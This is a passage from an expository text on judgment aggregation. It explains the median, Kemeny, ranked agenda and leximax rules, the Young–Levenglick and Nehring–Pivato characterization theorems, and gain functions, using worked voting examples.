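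For committees, choosing the order never helps. If some order can lead to the election of a candidate nobody wants, every order can, because the same votes can be cast with the candidates' names switched. Choosing the order also doesn't help when dividing a finely divisible budget among four or more claimants. Suppose three voters each give the whole budget to a different claimant. For each claimant, a majority then opposes giving even a small amount. If the group votes early to give each of these three less than a third of the budget, the rest must go to claimants whom no voter wanted to fund. Whatever the order, one can choose the three favored claimants so that the votes on small amounts for them come first.

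The 2013 version left open whether a suitable order exists for *separable* preferences, where voters rank packages of yes-or-no decisions and their preference on each decision does not depend on how the others are decided. The 2016 version reports an impossibility result for these preferences.

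## The median rule

The Condorcet admissible and Slater rules treat a majority of one vote the same as a unanimous vote, but the *median rule* takes the size of each majority into account. It returns the feasible judgment sets with the greatest total support, where a set's total support is the sum of the supports of its propositions.

### Support and disagreement

For the profile of seventeen voters, the three ways of restoring consistency have these totals:

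| Way of restoring consistency | p and r | p and s | q | p and q | t | Total support |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accept "p and q" | 10 | 10 | 13 | 6 | 10 | 49 |
| Reject q | 10 | 10 | 4 | 11 | 10 | 45 |
| Reject "p and r" and "p and s" | 7 | 7 | 13 | 11 | 10 | 48 |

No other feasible set can win. If a set is not Condorcet admissible, some other feasible set agrees with the majority wherever the first set does and on at least one more proposition. Because the number of voters is odd, that other set has greater support. The highest total is therefore 49, as Lang and colleagues report, and the median rule accepts "p and q" although 11 of the 17 voters reject it.

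Equivalently, the median rule returns the feasible sets that have the fewest disagreements with the voters, summed over all voters and issues. Each answer a voter gives either supports a set's verdict on that issue or disagrees with it, so with n voters and m issues, a set's total support and total disagreements add up to mn. The sets with the most support therefore have the fewest disagreements. The seventeen voters give 85 answers on five issues, and the winning set agrees with 49 of them and disagrees with 36.

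Margins give a quicker way to find the result. When a group takes the minority side of an issue, it loses as many votes as the majority's margin. The best set is therefore the one that overrules the smallest total margin. Accepting "p and q" overrules a margin of 5, rejecting q overrules a margin of 9, and rejecting both "p and r" and "p and s" overrules a total margin of 3 + 3 = 6.

The result also depends on how the agenda is written, as it did for the Slater rule. If the group removed "p and s" from the agenda, the loss from rejecting "p and r" would be only 3, and the group would reject "p and q" instead of accepting it.

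Researchers have introduced the rule under at least five names. Lang and colleagues list "prototype", "simple scoring rule" and "distance-based procedure" among them.

### Kemeny's rule

On the preference agenda, the median rule returns the rankings that differ from the ballots on the fewest pairs of candidates in total. John Kemeny proposed this method in 1959. According to Young and Levenglick's *A Consistent Extension of Condorcet's Election Principle* (1977), he was looking for a consensus among experts and derived this measure of distance between rankings from a list of geometric conditions. If three candidates form a majority cycle, Kemeny's rule reverses the majority with the smallest margin.

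Kemeny's rule also has a statistical interpretation. Suppose there is a correct ranking, and each further disagreement with it makes a ballot less probable by the same factor. The observed ballots are then most probable under the ranking with the fewest total disagreements. This reasoning relies on every ranking having the same number of other rankings at each distance. On the climate experts' agenda, "yes, yes, yes" has a feasible neighbor that differs on only one issue, while "yes, no, no" has none. An expert is therefore more likely to submit the correct set when it is "yes, no, no" than when it is "yes, yes, yes". As a result, the set that makes the votes most probable on this agenda need not be the median rule's output.

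Boehmer, Bredereck and Peters (2022) point out in *Rank Aggregation Using Scoring Rules* that Kemeny's rule is hard to compute, especially with many candidates. Even checking that a given ranking is a correct result is coNP-hard, so no known method is fast in every case. They consider this a problem for democratic uses, because outsiders cannot easily audit the outcome. The median rule is also hard to compute in general, since a method that was fast on every agenda would be fast for rankings too.

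### Reinforcement without unanimity

The median rule satisfies three of the four axioms, by results already proved:

- Total support is a sum over voters, so the proof for rules that add up scores gives reinforcement.
- Reinforcement implies homogeneity.
- An improvement for p raises the total of every set that contains p by one and lowers the total of every other set by one, so the rule passes the test for monotonicity.

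The median rule is also majority-preserving. A set scores highest on an issue by taking the majority side, so if some feasible sets do this on every issue that is not tied, those sets win.

In the earlier example of seven voters and three proposals, the Slater rule returned a three-way tie. The median rule rejects c, the proposal with the smallest majority, as reinforcement requires.

The median rule violates unanimity. In the conditional example, all three engineers accept p, the forecast that a river will flood. If the group accepts p, it has to overrule at least one two-to-one majority for each town. Each town's issues then contribute at most 5 to the total, and p contributes 3. If the group rejects p, it can follow every other majority, so each town contributes 6.

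| Towns | Best total with p | Best total without p | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 8 | 6 | accepts p |
| 2 | 13 | 12 | accepts p |
| 3 | 18 | 18 | tie |
| 4 | 23 | 24 | rejects p |

With three towns, the median rule violates strong unanimity, because one of the tied sets rejects p. With four, it also violates weak unanimity. The Slater rule already rejects p with two. Counting votes therefore protects a unanimous judgment better, but enough small majorities can still outweigh it. Because the median rule is homogeneous, it would also reject p for three million engineers divided in the same proportions once there were four towns.

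The second definition explains why the rule does this. If the group rejects p, each engineer disagrees with it on five of the thirteen issues, p and one issue for each town, for a total of 15 disagreements. If the group accepts p, there are at least 16. Overruling the forecast that all three engineers share therefore adds three disagreements about the flood and avoids four about the towns. That is reasonable only if a disagreement about the flood matters little more to an engineer than a disagreement about one road.

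On many agendas this problem does not arise. When no issue is tied, every output of the median rule is Condorcet admissible, so the theorem about minimal inconsistent sets with at most three members applies. On rankings, the swap argument used for the Slater rule also works with vote counts. If every voter ranks c above d, then for any third candidate, at least as many voters rank c above that candidate as rank d above it. Swapping c and d in a ranking that places d above c therefore increases its support.

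The median rule also avoids two of the earlier violations. In the club election, it elects Eva and one of Ana, Ben and Carl, who have one vote each. It never elects Dan, who has no votes. In the court case with three premises, denying damages and rejecting one premise has a total support of 8, while awarding damages has 6. The rule therefore denies damages, as every judge does, but leaves a tie over which premise to reject.

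### The Young–Levenglick theorem

Young and Levenglick wanted to combine Condorcet's principle with the reinforcement that Borda's points satisfy, and they showed that a rule for rankings can have both. Their theorem, which appeared in a journal in 1978, says that Kemeny's rule is the only rule for rankings that satisfies three axioms:

- *Neutrality*: the rule treats all candidates alike.
- *Reinforcement*, applied to complete rankings.
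- A *Condorcet condition* on neighbors in the output. If a majority prefers x to y, no output ranking places y immediately above x. If x and y tie and are neighbors in an output ranking, swapping them gives another output ranking.

The Condorcet condition follows from majority preservation and reinforcement together, although unlike majority preservation it also applies when there is a cycle. Suppose a majority in profile P prefers x to y, yet some output ranking R places y immediately above x. Let R′ be R with x and y swapped, and add a large group of voters, half submitting R and half R′. These voters agree on every pair except x and y, on which they are evenly split, so on their own they produce a tie between R and R′. By reinforcement, R must still be an output after they join P. But if there are enough of them, they decide every pair except x and y, and the original majority decides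 that one. The majority verdicts then form R′, so majority preservation allows no other output, which is a contradiction. The same construction proves the part about ties.

Each axiom excludes some plausible rules. Without neutrality, a rule could count votes on some pairs of candidates more heavily than votes on others. Without the Condorcet condition, a rule could measure compromise differently. *The Squared Kemeny Rule for Averaging Rankings* (2024) studies a rule that squares the distance between each ballot and the output before adding. It satisfies neutrality, reinforcement and continuity. Suppose two voters rank the candidates a, b, c and a third ranks them c, b, a. Kemeny's rule returns the first two voters' ranking, as the Condorcet condition requires. The squared distances from that ranking add up to 0 + 0 + 9 = 9, while those from b, a, c add up to 1 + 1 + 4 = 6. The squared rule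 returns a tie between b, a, c and a, c, b, which are both one step closer to the third voter's ranking.

Boehmer and colleagues describe another characterization, which Young published in 1988. It replaces the Condorcet condition with unanimity and the requirement that removing the first or last candidate in the output ranking does not change the order of the rest. Kemeny's rule is the only one that satisfies these two conditions, reinforcement, and equal treatment of voters and candidates.

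### Why the theorem does not extend to other agendas

All pairs of candidates play the same role in a ranking, so neutrality requires the rule to treat all issues equally. On most agendas the issues have different logical roles, so neutrality only requires the rule to respect whatever symmetries the agenda has. Nehring and Pivato point out that there are usually few or none.

Suppose that, on the climate experts' agenda, 4 of 13 experts hold the first expert's judgment set, 5 hold the second's, and 4 hold the third's. Then p has 9 supporters, "if p then q" has 8, and not-q has 9. These three majority judgments are inconsistent. The median rule rejects the conditional, because its majority has a margin of 3 and the other two have margins of 5.

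Another rule counts every vote on the conditional twice. Its penalty is 6 for rejecting the conditional and 5 for either rejecting p or accepting q, so it returns a tie between the last two. The rule still adds up scores, so it satisfies reinforcement, and it follows the majority whenever the majority verdicts are consistent. It also satisfies neutrality, because no symmetry of the agenda exchanges the conditional with another issue. Both rules therefore satisfy the Young–Levenglick axioms here.

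Mathematicians had already characterized the median rule outside rankings, but mostly for agendas on which majorities never conflict. They worked with *median graphs*, networks in which any three points have exactly one median, meaning a point with the smallest total distance to all three. Feasible judgment sets have this structure when no minimal inconsistent set has more than two members. *A simple axiomatization of the median procedure on median graphs* simplifies a characterization from 1998. In *Five axioms for location functions on median graphs*, McMorris, Mulder and colleagues examine whether two such characterizations contain redundant axioms. One of the two uses equal treatment of voters, reinforcement, and *betweenness*, which requires the output for two voters to be everything between their positions.

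On these agendas, the median rule is the same as majority voting on each issue. Nehring and Pivato add that majority preservation alone uniquely determines the median rule on these agendas and no others. A characterization that covers inconsistent majorities needs a condition on how majorities of different sizes compare.

### Supermajority efficiency

Nehring and Pivato (2013), in *Majority rule in the absence of a majority*, proposed the principle that smaller supermajorities must yield to larger ones. To apply it, choose a threshold and count how many of a set's verdicts have a majority at least that large. A feasible set is *supermajority efficient* if no other feasible set does at least as well at every threshold and better at some threshold. For the seventeen voters, the counts are:

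| Way of restoring consistency | At least 13 votes | At least 11 votes | At least 10 votes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accept "p and q" | 1 | 1 | 4 |
| Reject q | 0 | 1 | 4 |
| Reject "p and r" and "p and s" | 1 | 2 | 3 |

Accepting "p and q" keeps at least as many majorities as rejecting q at every threshold, and more at the highest, so rejecting q is not efficient, even though the Slater rule allows it. The other two options are efficient, because one keeps more majorities overall and the other keeps more of the larger ones.

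Supermajority efficiency also excludes the rule that counts the conditional twice. For the thirteen experts, rejecting the conditional keeps two majorities of 9, while either of that rule's outputs keeps one majority of 9 and one of 8. Supermajority efficiency counts all issues equally, so the conditional's logical role cannot make up for its smaller majority.

On some agendas, the principle alone determines the outcome. Nehring and Pivato give the example of electing a committee of fixed size when all the candidates have different margins. The only efficient committee consists of the candidates with the highest margins, even if some of those margins are negative. A university might also require a minimum number of members from each group of disciplines. The efficient committee then consists of enough of each group's best-supported candidates to meet its minimum, plus the best-supported of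 the remaining candidates. If requirements for discipline, academic rank and gender overlap, several committees may be efficient. The median rule elects the permitted committee with the highest total support.

In these elections, voters may approve any number of candidates, but the committee has a fixed size. Nehring and Pivato therefore let the voters' judgment sets satisfy fewer constraints than the group's. The median rule needs no change because it can count a committee's disagreements with any ballot, even one that doesn't describe a permitted committee.

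### Consistency across several problems

Supermajority efficiency allows a rule to compare majorities differently in different profiles. Suppose that one of the first six voters in the seventeen-voter profile adopts the answers of the next four. The majority against "p and q" grows to a margin of 7, and "p and r" and "p and s" keep their margins of 3. Now imagine a rule that makes these choices:

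- In the new profile it accepts "p and q", so it gives up one majority with a margin of 7 to keep two with margins of 3.
- In the original profile it rejects "p and r" and "p and s", so it gives up two majorities with margins of 3 to keep one with a margin of 5.

Each choice is efficient by itself, but the two together are inefficient. If the rule reversed both, the group would keep a majority with a margin of 7 instead of one with a margin of 5, and would still keep two majorities with margins of 3.

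*Ensemble supermajority efficiency* excludes such rules. It combines any number of problems with the same agenda and possibly different profiles into one large problem. If the rule solves each problem separately, the combined result must also be supermajority efficient. Nehring and Pivato give the example of an academic electorate that appoints several committees at once, or a new committee every year. The problems may be hypothetical, since the purpose is to test whether the rule makes the same trade-offs everywhere.

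They combine this axiom with continuity. Suppose J is an output for every profile in a sequence, and the share of voters holding each judgment set approaches its share in a profile P. Continuity requires J to be an output for P as well. Small errors in recording votes then cannot exclude an output unless it was tied with another.

A rule that satisfies both axioms must be an additive majority rule, in which a majority's weight increases with its margin but need not be proportional to it. On a large class of agendas, adding reinforcement requires the weight to be proportional to the margin.

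### The Nehring–Pivato theorem

In *Majority rule in the absence of a majority Part II*, Nehring and Pivato (2011) asked whether the Young–Levenglick theorem extends to other agendas. They answered this only for additive majority rules, with a further restriction on how the weights could grow. In a later paper (preprint 2018, journal version 2022), they derived the additive form from the axioms and did not need the restriction.

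The theorem has one condition on the input (the judgment sets that voters may submit), which is that it must be *thick*. If each set is written as a list with +1 for yes and −1 for no, the average of the voters' lists gives the margin on each issue as a share of the electorate. The input is thick if no linear equation holds among these margins for every profile. It is not thick if the agenda lists the same question twice, because the two margins are always equal, or if ballots must name exactly two of five candidates, because the five margins always add up to −1. Rankings are thick, and so are ballots on which voters may approve any number of candidates.

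If the input is thick, the median rule is the only rule that satisfies ensemble supermajority efficiency, continuity and reinforcement. The theorem puts no condition on which judgment sets the group may adopt. It does not assume neutrality, because every additive majority rule already treats the issues alike. Nehring and Pivato aim for a theorem that applies to many agendas. They do not claim to improve on Young and Levenglick's result for rankings, since their own assumptions are stronger overall.

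The proof has to show that a weight proportional to the margin would give the same outputs as the rule's own weights, which on some agendas need not be proportional. In committee elections with a fixed number of seats, for example, the same candidates win under any weight that increases with the margin. Nehring and Pivato therefore study profiles in which exactly two judgment sets tie.

Each profile corresponds to a point whose coordinates are the margins on the issues. By reinforcement, if J is an output at two points, it is an output at every point on the line segment between them. By continuity, the region where J is an output includes its boundary. The space therefore divides into convex regions, one for each possible output, and neighboring regions meet along flat boundaries. It remains to show that these boundaries are the same as the median rule's.

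Suppose J and K share such a boundary and differ on at least three issues. If they are tied and the margin in J's favor on one issue rises slightly, reducing it on a second issue can restore the tie. Because the boundary is flat, the ratio of these two changes is the same at every nearby tie. Adjusting the margin on a third issue keeps the sets tied when the first issue starts from a different margin and the second from the same one. The same small increase on the first issue must then have the same effect on the total weight at both starting points. Repeating this argument shows that an extra vote counts equally at every margin that matters, as it does under the median rule.

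If J and K differ on only one or two issues, supermajority efficiency directly determines the boundary between them. If they differ on one issue, they tie only when the voters are evenly split on it. If they differ on two, they tie only when J's advantage on one issue equals K's advantage on the other. The median rule produces ties in the same cases.

None of the three axioms is redundant:

- An additive majority rule whose weights are a continuous function of the margin satisfies ensemble supermajority efficiency and continuity, but it violates reinforcement unless it is the median rule.
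- The rule that counts the conditional twice satisfies continuity and reinforcement but violates supermajority efficiency. The same is true of most rules that add up scores.
- A rule can take the median rule's output and break ties by a fixed order of the judgment sets. It still satisfies ensemble supermajority efficiency and reinforcement but violates continuity. If J comes before K in the order, K can win in profiles arbitrarily close to a tie and still lose at the tie itself.

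### Weights for issues

The theorem assumes that all issues count equally. Nehring and Pivato think this is natural for rankings but arbitrary for a court, where premises and conclusions have different roles. A *weighted median rule* multiplies the votes on each issue by a fixed positive weight. The proofs of reinforcement, homogeneity, monotonicity and majority preservation still work for this rule.

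In the court case with three premises, suppose each premise has weight 1 and damages have weight w. Denying damages means overruling the majority on one premise, which adds 1 to the total weighted disagreement with the judges. Awarding them means overruling a unanimous judgment, which adds 3w. If w is below 1/3, the court awards damages that every judge would deny. As the weight of the conclusion approaches zero, the result approaches that of the premise-based rule. If the conclusion has a heavy weight, the judges' votes on it decide the verdict, and their views on the premises matter only for choosing among explanations of that verdict.

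Weights can also protect a unanimous judgment, but no fixed weight is enough for every number of towns. If the forecast of a flood has weight 2, the tie in the conditional example occurs at six towns instead of three.

Weights can represent importance, frequency or probability. A group assigning ministers to a cabinet may give the more important positions greater weight, and the rule then tends to put better-supported candidates in them. When a group must make one decision for different situations, it can weight each situation by how often it occurs. Suppose a swimming pool must either always allow diving or always forbid it. Voters favor allowing it when the pool is quiet, by a margin of 10 percentage points, and favor forbidding it when the pool is crowded, by 60 points. If the pool is quiet 80% of the time, the weighted margins are 8 points for allowing diving and 12 for forbidding it,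 so the group forbids it. Nehring and Pivato apply the same model to decisions under uncertainty, weighting each possible situation by its probability. Their example is Scotland's 2014 independence referendum, when voters did not know future oil prices or whether an independent Scotland could join the European Union.

If votes are evidence, the weights can reflect how reliable the voters are. Suppose voters judge each issue independently, so that their judgments may be inconsistent, and are right on a given issue with probability r. Then the feasible set that makes their votes most probable is the weighted median, where that issue has weight log(r/(1 − r)). An issue on which voters are right 90% of the time counts twice as much as one on which they are right 75% of the time, because log 9 is twice log 3.

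With unequal weights, the three axioms no longer always single out one rule, even when supermajority efficiency takes the weights into account. Suppose a group can accept at most two of the proposals a, b and c, and a has weight 3 while the others have weight 1. Ten voters submit these judgments:

| | a | b | c |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 voters | yes | yes | no |
| 3 voters | yes | no | yes |
| 4 voters | no | yes | yes |
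| Margin | 2 | 4 | 4 |
| Weight × margin | 6 | 4 | 4 |
| Weight × margin squared | 12 | 16 | 16 |

The weighted median rule keeps a and rejects b or c, while a rule that squares the margins before applying the weights rejects a. The rule with squared margins still satisfies reinforcement on this agenda, because it is equivalent to a weighted median rule in which a has a weight of √3 (about 1.73) instead of 3. When all three proposals have majorities, the group drops the one with the lowest value, and 3 times a's squared margin is less than b's squared margin exactly when √3 times a's margin is less than b's margin.

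The proof breaks down here because the tied sets differ on only two issues. With equal weights, supermajority efficiency fixes such ties, but with unequal weights it does not. Nehring and Pivato's theorem for weighted issues therefore adds conditions which ensure that some tie involves at least three issues. Either of two combinations is enough:

- The group's feasible sets are *rugged*, and every combination of majority verdicts, consistent or not, can arise from some profile. Rugged means that some infeasible combination of verdicts has two best feasible approximations that change different numbers of verdicts. An approximation is best in this sense if no other feasible set lies between it and the combination.
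- The group's feasible sets are *distal*, and the input is thick. Distal means that two feasible sets differ on at least three issues and no other feasible set lies between them.

The seventeen voters' agenda is rugged because two of the three ways to restore consistency overrule one majority and the third overrules two. With the three proposals, the only infeasible combination accepts all of them, and each best approximation changes exactly one verdict, so this agenda is not rugged. Rankings satisfy the first combination of conditions, so the weighted theorem covers a group that cares more about some comparisons between candidates than about others.

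Giving an issue a weight of 3 has the same effect as listing it three times with equal weights. If the ten voters' agenda lists issue a three times, the rule with squared margins satisfies all the axioms of the unweighted theorem but differs from the median rule. The theorem does not apply because the three copies always have the same margin, so the input is not thick.

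## The ranked agenda and leximax rules

Under the median rule, enough small majorities can together outweigh a unanimous judgment. The *ranked agenda rule* prevents this by deciding the issues with the largest majorities first.

### Accepting propositions in order of support

The procedure has three steps:

1. List all the propositions on the agenda, including negations, from the highest support to the lowest.
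2. Accept the first one.
3. Go down the list, accepting each proposition that is consistent with those already accepted and skipping the others.

If several propositions have the same support, they may come in any order, and the rule returns every judgment set that some order produces.

For the profile of seventeen voters, the list begins like this:

| Proposition | Support | Decision |
|---|---|---|
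| q | 13 | accept |
| not "p and q" | 11 | accept |
| p and r | 10 | skip, because with q it implies "p and q" |
| p and s | 10 | skip, for the same reason |
| t | 10 | accept |

The order of the last three makes no difference. Further down the list, the group accepts the negations of the two propositions it skipped, so it rejects both "p and r" and "p and s". The Slater rule excludes this option, and the median rule accepts "p and q" instead. The ranked agenda rule overrules two majorities of 10 because keeping them would require overruling a majority of 11 or one of 13.

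With an odd number of voters, the procedure is a form of sequential majority voting, so every output is Condorcet admissible. Here the votes, rather than the chairperson, determine the order of the issues.

Listing an issue twice does not affect the result, because the copy has the same support as the original, and once the group has decided one, the other follows. Under the Slater and median rules, a copy can change the result. Nehring and Pivato name this sensitivity to copies as a possible reason to depart from the median rule, along with the rule's failure to protect unanimous judgments.

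### Leximax

The *leximax rule* also gives priority to larger majorities, but it counts how many majorities of each size a judgment set keeps. It compares two sets by their counts at the largest size, then at each smaller size until the counts differ. The set with the higher count at that size beats the other, and the rule returns every set that no other set beats.

For the seventeen voters, leximax first rules out rejecting q because that would override the majority of 13. The other two options keep that majority, but only rejecting both "p and r" and "p and s" also keeps the majority of 11. Leximax therefore gives the same result as the ranked agenda rule. According to Nehring and Pivato, the two rules always agree when no two majorities are the same size.

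Lang and colleagues give a profile of fifteen voters in which ties make a difference. Without one unrelated issue, it looks like this:

| Voters | p and q | p | q | p and r | q and r |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 voters | no | yes | no | yes | no |
| 5 voters | no | no | yes | no | yes |
| 4 voters | yes | yes | yes | yes | yes |
| 1 voter | yes | yes | yes | no | no |
| Majority | no (10) | yes (10) | yes (10) | yes (9) | yes (9) |

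The three majorities of 10 conflict, and the ranked agenda rule skips whichever it considers last, so it has three outputs. It can keep both majorities of 9 if it skips the majority against "p and q", but only one majority of 9 if it skips the majority for p or the one for q. All three outputs keep two majorities of 10, so leximax returns only the one that also keeps both majorities of 9.

The other two outputs of the ranked agenda rule are therefore not supermajority efficient. Leximax outputs are always supermajority efficient.

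Leximax, however, violates continuity. Suppose the group must either keep one majority or keep two others. If the first is larger than each of the others, leximax keeps it, however small the difference. If all three are equal, leximax keeps the two. The ranked agenda rule returns both options at the tie. It is continuous in general, because an order of propositions that is allowed arbitrarily close to a tie is also allowed at the tie.

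### Elections

On the preference agenda, the ranked agenda rule is the same as *ranked pairs*, a method that Nicolaus Tideman proposed in 1987. It goes through the pairs of candidates from the largest majority to the smallest and accepts each majority verdict unless doing so would complete a cycle.

With three candidates, it reverses the smallest majority in a cycle, as Kemeny's rule does. With four, the two methods can elect different candidates. Suppose the majorities have these margins:

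- b beats c, b beats d, and c beats d, each by 9.
- d beats a by 5.
- a beats b and c, each by 3.

Ranked pairs accepts the first four verdicts and has to skip the last two, so the ranking is b, c, d, a. Kemeny's rule gives a, b, c, d, because this ranking overrules one verdict with a margin of 5 instead of two with margins of 3.

An election that needs only a winner can use the looser constraint that some candidate must be above all the others. Each verdict the group accepts then eliminates a candidate, until only one is left. Candidates are eliminated in order of their largest defeat, so the winner is the one whose largest defeat is smallest, as under the *maximin* voting rule. In the example, this rule elects b, who loses only to a, by 3. Leximax chooses from among the maximin winners.

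The *no-show paradox* occurs when a voter gets a better result by staying home. In *Condorcet-Consistent Choice* (2024), Brandt and colleagues prove that a homogeneous rule for three candidates that always elects the Condorcet winner can avoid this paradox only if it chooses from among the maximin winners.

### Unanimity, homogeneity and monotonicity

The ranked agenda rule satisfies strong unanimity. The propositions that every voter accepts are consistent with one another, because they all belong to each voter's judgment set. They come first on the list, so the group accepts all of them, whatever their order.

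The same argument applies to smaller majorities. For any threshold of at least half of the voters, if all the majorities above it are consistent with one another, the group accepts them all before it considers anything else. Nehring and Pivato call this property *core selection*. Leximax has it too, because a set that keeps all these majorities has more majorities than any set that gives one up, at the largest size where the two sets differ. With the threshold at one half, core selection means that the group never overrules a consistent majority set.

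In the conditional example, both rules therefore accept the engineers' unanimous forecast of a flood, however many towns are on the agenda. For each town, the group must then overrule one of three two-to-one majorities. The three majorities are the same size, so the rules allow any choice, and k towns give 3ᵏ tied outputs.

Both rules are homogeneous. Copying the electorate k times multiplies every proposition's support by k, so the order of the propositions and the ties between them stay the same.

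To prove monotonicity, it helps to describe the ranked agenda rule without the procedure. Take the issues on which two feasible sets J and K differ, and find the largest majorities among them. Say that J *beats* K if J takes the majority side on all of these. The outputs are exactly the sets that no other set beats. Lang and colleagues use an equivalent definition, and the proof has two parts:

- Suppose K beats J. When the procedure reaches the first of the largest majorities on which they differ, any propositions from J that it has accepted are also in K. The majority verdict is in K as well, so it is consistent with them and the procedure accepts it. The result cannot be J.
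- Suppose J is not an output. Run the procedure with J's propositions first in every tie. At some point it accepts a proposition outside J for the first time. By then it has accepted everything in J with at least as much support, so the resulting set beats J.

Suppose J beats K before an improvement for p. If both sets contain p, or neither does, the improvement doesn't affect the comparison. If J contains p and K does not, it can only strengthen a majority on J's side or weaken one on K's side. The largest majorities on which they differ are still all on J's side, so J still beats K. The rule therefore passes the test for monotonicity.

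Leximax satisfies monotonicity for a similar reason. When J contains p and K does not, the improvement can raise one of J's majorities by one vote or lower one of K's by one vote. Neither change can put K ahead of J.

### Why reinforcement fails

Suppose a town must decide whether to keep its tax rate (c), build a stadium (a), build a library (b₁) and build a pool (b₂). It cannot afford the stadium together with the library or the pool unless it raises the tax rate. Nineteen voters submit these judgments:

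| | Keep tax rate (c) | Stadium (a) | Library (b₁) | Pool (b₂) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7 voters | yes | no | yes | yes |
| 6 voters | yes | yes | no | no |
| 3 voters | no | yes | yes | yes |
| 3 voters | no | yes | yes | no |
| Support | 13 | 12 | 13 | 10 |

The ranked agenda rule first accepts keeping the tax rate and building the library, in either order. It then skips the stadium and accepts building the pool.

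A second group of nineteen has the same judgments with the library and the pool exchanged. The pool now has 13 supporters and the library 10, but the outcome is the same. Since both groups return only this judgment set, reinforcement requires the merged group to return it too. The merged support is:

| | Keep tax rate (c) | Stadium (a) | Library (b₁) | Pool (b₂) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First group | 13 | 12 | 13 | 10 |
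| Second group | 13 | 12 | 10 | 13 |
| Merged group | 26 | 24 | 23 | 23 |

The stadium now comes second on the list. The group accepts the tax rate and the stadium, and has to skip the library and the pool. The two groups each rejected the stadium when they voted separately, but they accept it when they vote together.

In each group, a different project has more support than the stadium and blocks it. Merging the groups averages the library's strong result in one group with its weak result in the other, and likewise for the pool. The stadium has the same support in both groups, so it moves ahead of the library and the pool.

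Leximax gives the same three results. Its outputs are always among those of the ranked agenda rule, because a set that beats another in the sense used above also has the higher count at the largest size where their counts differ. So when the ranked agenda rule returns a single set, leximax returns the same one.

The median rule rejects the stadium every time. In the merged group, this overrules a margin of 10, while rejecting the library and the pool would overrule two margins of 8.

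The example also shows a drawback of giving larger majorities absolute priority. Suppose there were ten small projects instead of two, five with the same votes as the library and five with the same votes as the pool. Each group would still reject the stadium, but the merged group would build it and reject all ten projects, overruling ten majorities of 23 to uphold one of 24.

### Gain functions

The median rule and leximax are both additive majority rules, a family that Nehring and Pivato analyzed in full in a 2019 article. Each rule in the family has a *gain function* φ, which converts a proposition's margin, measured as a share of the electorate from −1 to 1, into a score. A feasible set's total score is the sum of φ(margin) over the propositions it contains.

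The gain function must be increasing, so that a larger majority always counts for more. We can also assume that φ(−r) = −φ(r), because the group can only follow or overrule a majority with margin r, so only the difference between φ(r) and φ(−r) matters.

A simple gain function raises the size of the margin to a power d and keeps its sign. With d = 1 this gives the median rule. The larger d is, the more priority the rule gives to the size of majorities over their number. Doubling a margin multiplies its gain by 2ᵈ. Nehring and Pivato note that with d = 2, for example, one majority of 70% balances four majorities of 60%, since their margins are 40 and 20 percentage points.

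For the seventeen voters, these are the losses from overruling majorities, leaving out a factor that all three options share:

| Way of restoring consistency | Margins overruled | Loss with d = 1 | Loss with d = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accept "p and q" | 5 | 5 | 25 |
| Reject q | 9 | 9 | 81 |
| Reject "p and r" and "p and s" | 3 and 3 | 6 | 18 |

The group accepts "p and q" when d is below about 1.36, as under the median rule, and rejects "p and r" and "p and s" when d is above that, as under leximax. The outcome of the four-candidate election changes at the same value of d, because it involves the same choice between one margin of 5 and two margins of 3.

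In the conditional example, the forecast of a flood has a margin of 1, and each two-to-one majority has a margin of 1/3. Rejecting the forecast loses 1, and keeping it loses (1/3)ᵈ for each of the k towns. The group therefore keeps the forecast as long as k is below 3ᵈ. The two options tie at three towns when d = 1, nine when d = 2 and 27 when d = 3. Raising d protects the unanimous judgment better, but for any finite d, enough towns can still overturn it.

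For a fixed agenda and number of voters, some finite power is enough. With n voters, the largest margin short of unanimity is (n − 2)/n. Raising it to a high enough power makes it so small that all the other issues together cannot outweigh one unanimous judgment. As the number of voters grows, this margin approaches 1, so the power has to increase.

Leximax is the limit of this process. It requires a gain function under which a larger majority outweighs any number of smaller ones, but no real-valued function does this for electorates of every size. Nehring and Pivato therefore allow gains to be *hyperreal numbers*, which include infinite and infinitely small quantities. When the power d is infinite, the rule is exactly leximax and always protects unanimity.

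At the other extreme, as d approaches zero, the rule first counts majorities and then uses their sizes only to choose among the Slater outputs. The Slater rule itself is not in the family, because it gives all majorities the same score.

The shape of the gain function also determines how much one voter's change of mind matters. When d is above 1, a change of mind has more effect on issues where the other voters largely agree. Nehring and Pivato find this attractive near unanimity, because a single dissent turns complete agreement into disagreement. When d is below 1, a change of mind has more effect on closely divided issues, where it may reverse the majority. They consider this less plausible, though not outlandish.

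All additive majority rules are homogeneous, because they express margins as shares. They are also monotonic, because an improvement for p raises the total of every set that contains p by a fixed amount and lowers the total of every other set by a fixed amount. But Nehring and Pivato proved that, on thick agendas, the median rule is the only additive majority rule with a continuous, real-valued gain function to satisfy reinforcement.

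The town's vote illustrates why the gain has to be linear. In the first group, the library and the pool have margins of 7/19 and 1/19. In the merged group, both have margins of 4/19. Leaving out the common denominator, linear gain makes the two projects together worth 8 in either case. With d = 4, they are worth 7⁴ + 1⁴ = 2,402 in the first group but only 4⁴ + 4⁴ = 512 in the merged group. The stadium is worth 5⁴ = 625 in both, so it loses in each group but wins when they merge. With d = 3, this reversal doesn't occur here, since the stadium is worth 125 and the two projects 128 in the merged group, but it does occur for other profiles.

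In the abstract of their 2019 article, Nehring and Pivato describe the aim as finding the most plausible consensus view, and reinforcement is less compelling for that aim than for finding a compromise. But someone who defends a non-linear gain on these grounds has to explain why the two groups' votes are better evidence for the stadium when combined than when taken separately.

*Decomposition* provides a separate argument for the family as a whole. It requires that the group can decide two logically unrelated parts of an agenda separately and combine the results. A rule that used linear gain on one agenda and squares on another could be supermajority efficient on each. But if the group combined the two agendas, its decisions could give up a larger majority in one part for a smaller one in the other.

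Nehring and Pivato prove that any supermajority efficient rule that satisfies decomposition always chooses from among the outputs of some additive majority rule. The two rules differ only in exceptional profiles, and they never differ if the first is also continuous. The ranked agenda rule satisfies decomposition and continuity, so it falls outside the family of additive majority rules only because its ties can include sets that are not supermajority efficient.

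## Rules that remove voters or change judgments until majorities agree

The rules in the last three sections leave the votes unchanged and choose which majority verdicts to overrule. Two other rules make the smallest change to the votes that makes the majority verdicts consistent, and then adopt those verdicts.

- The *Young rule* removes as few voters as possible. It returns every feasible completion of the remaining voters' majority set, for every smallest removal that works.
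- The *minimal profile change rule* keeps all the voters but reverses as few of their individual judgments as possible. A reversal changes one voter's answer on one issue, and each voter's new judgment set must be feasible.

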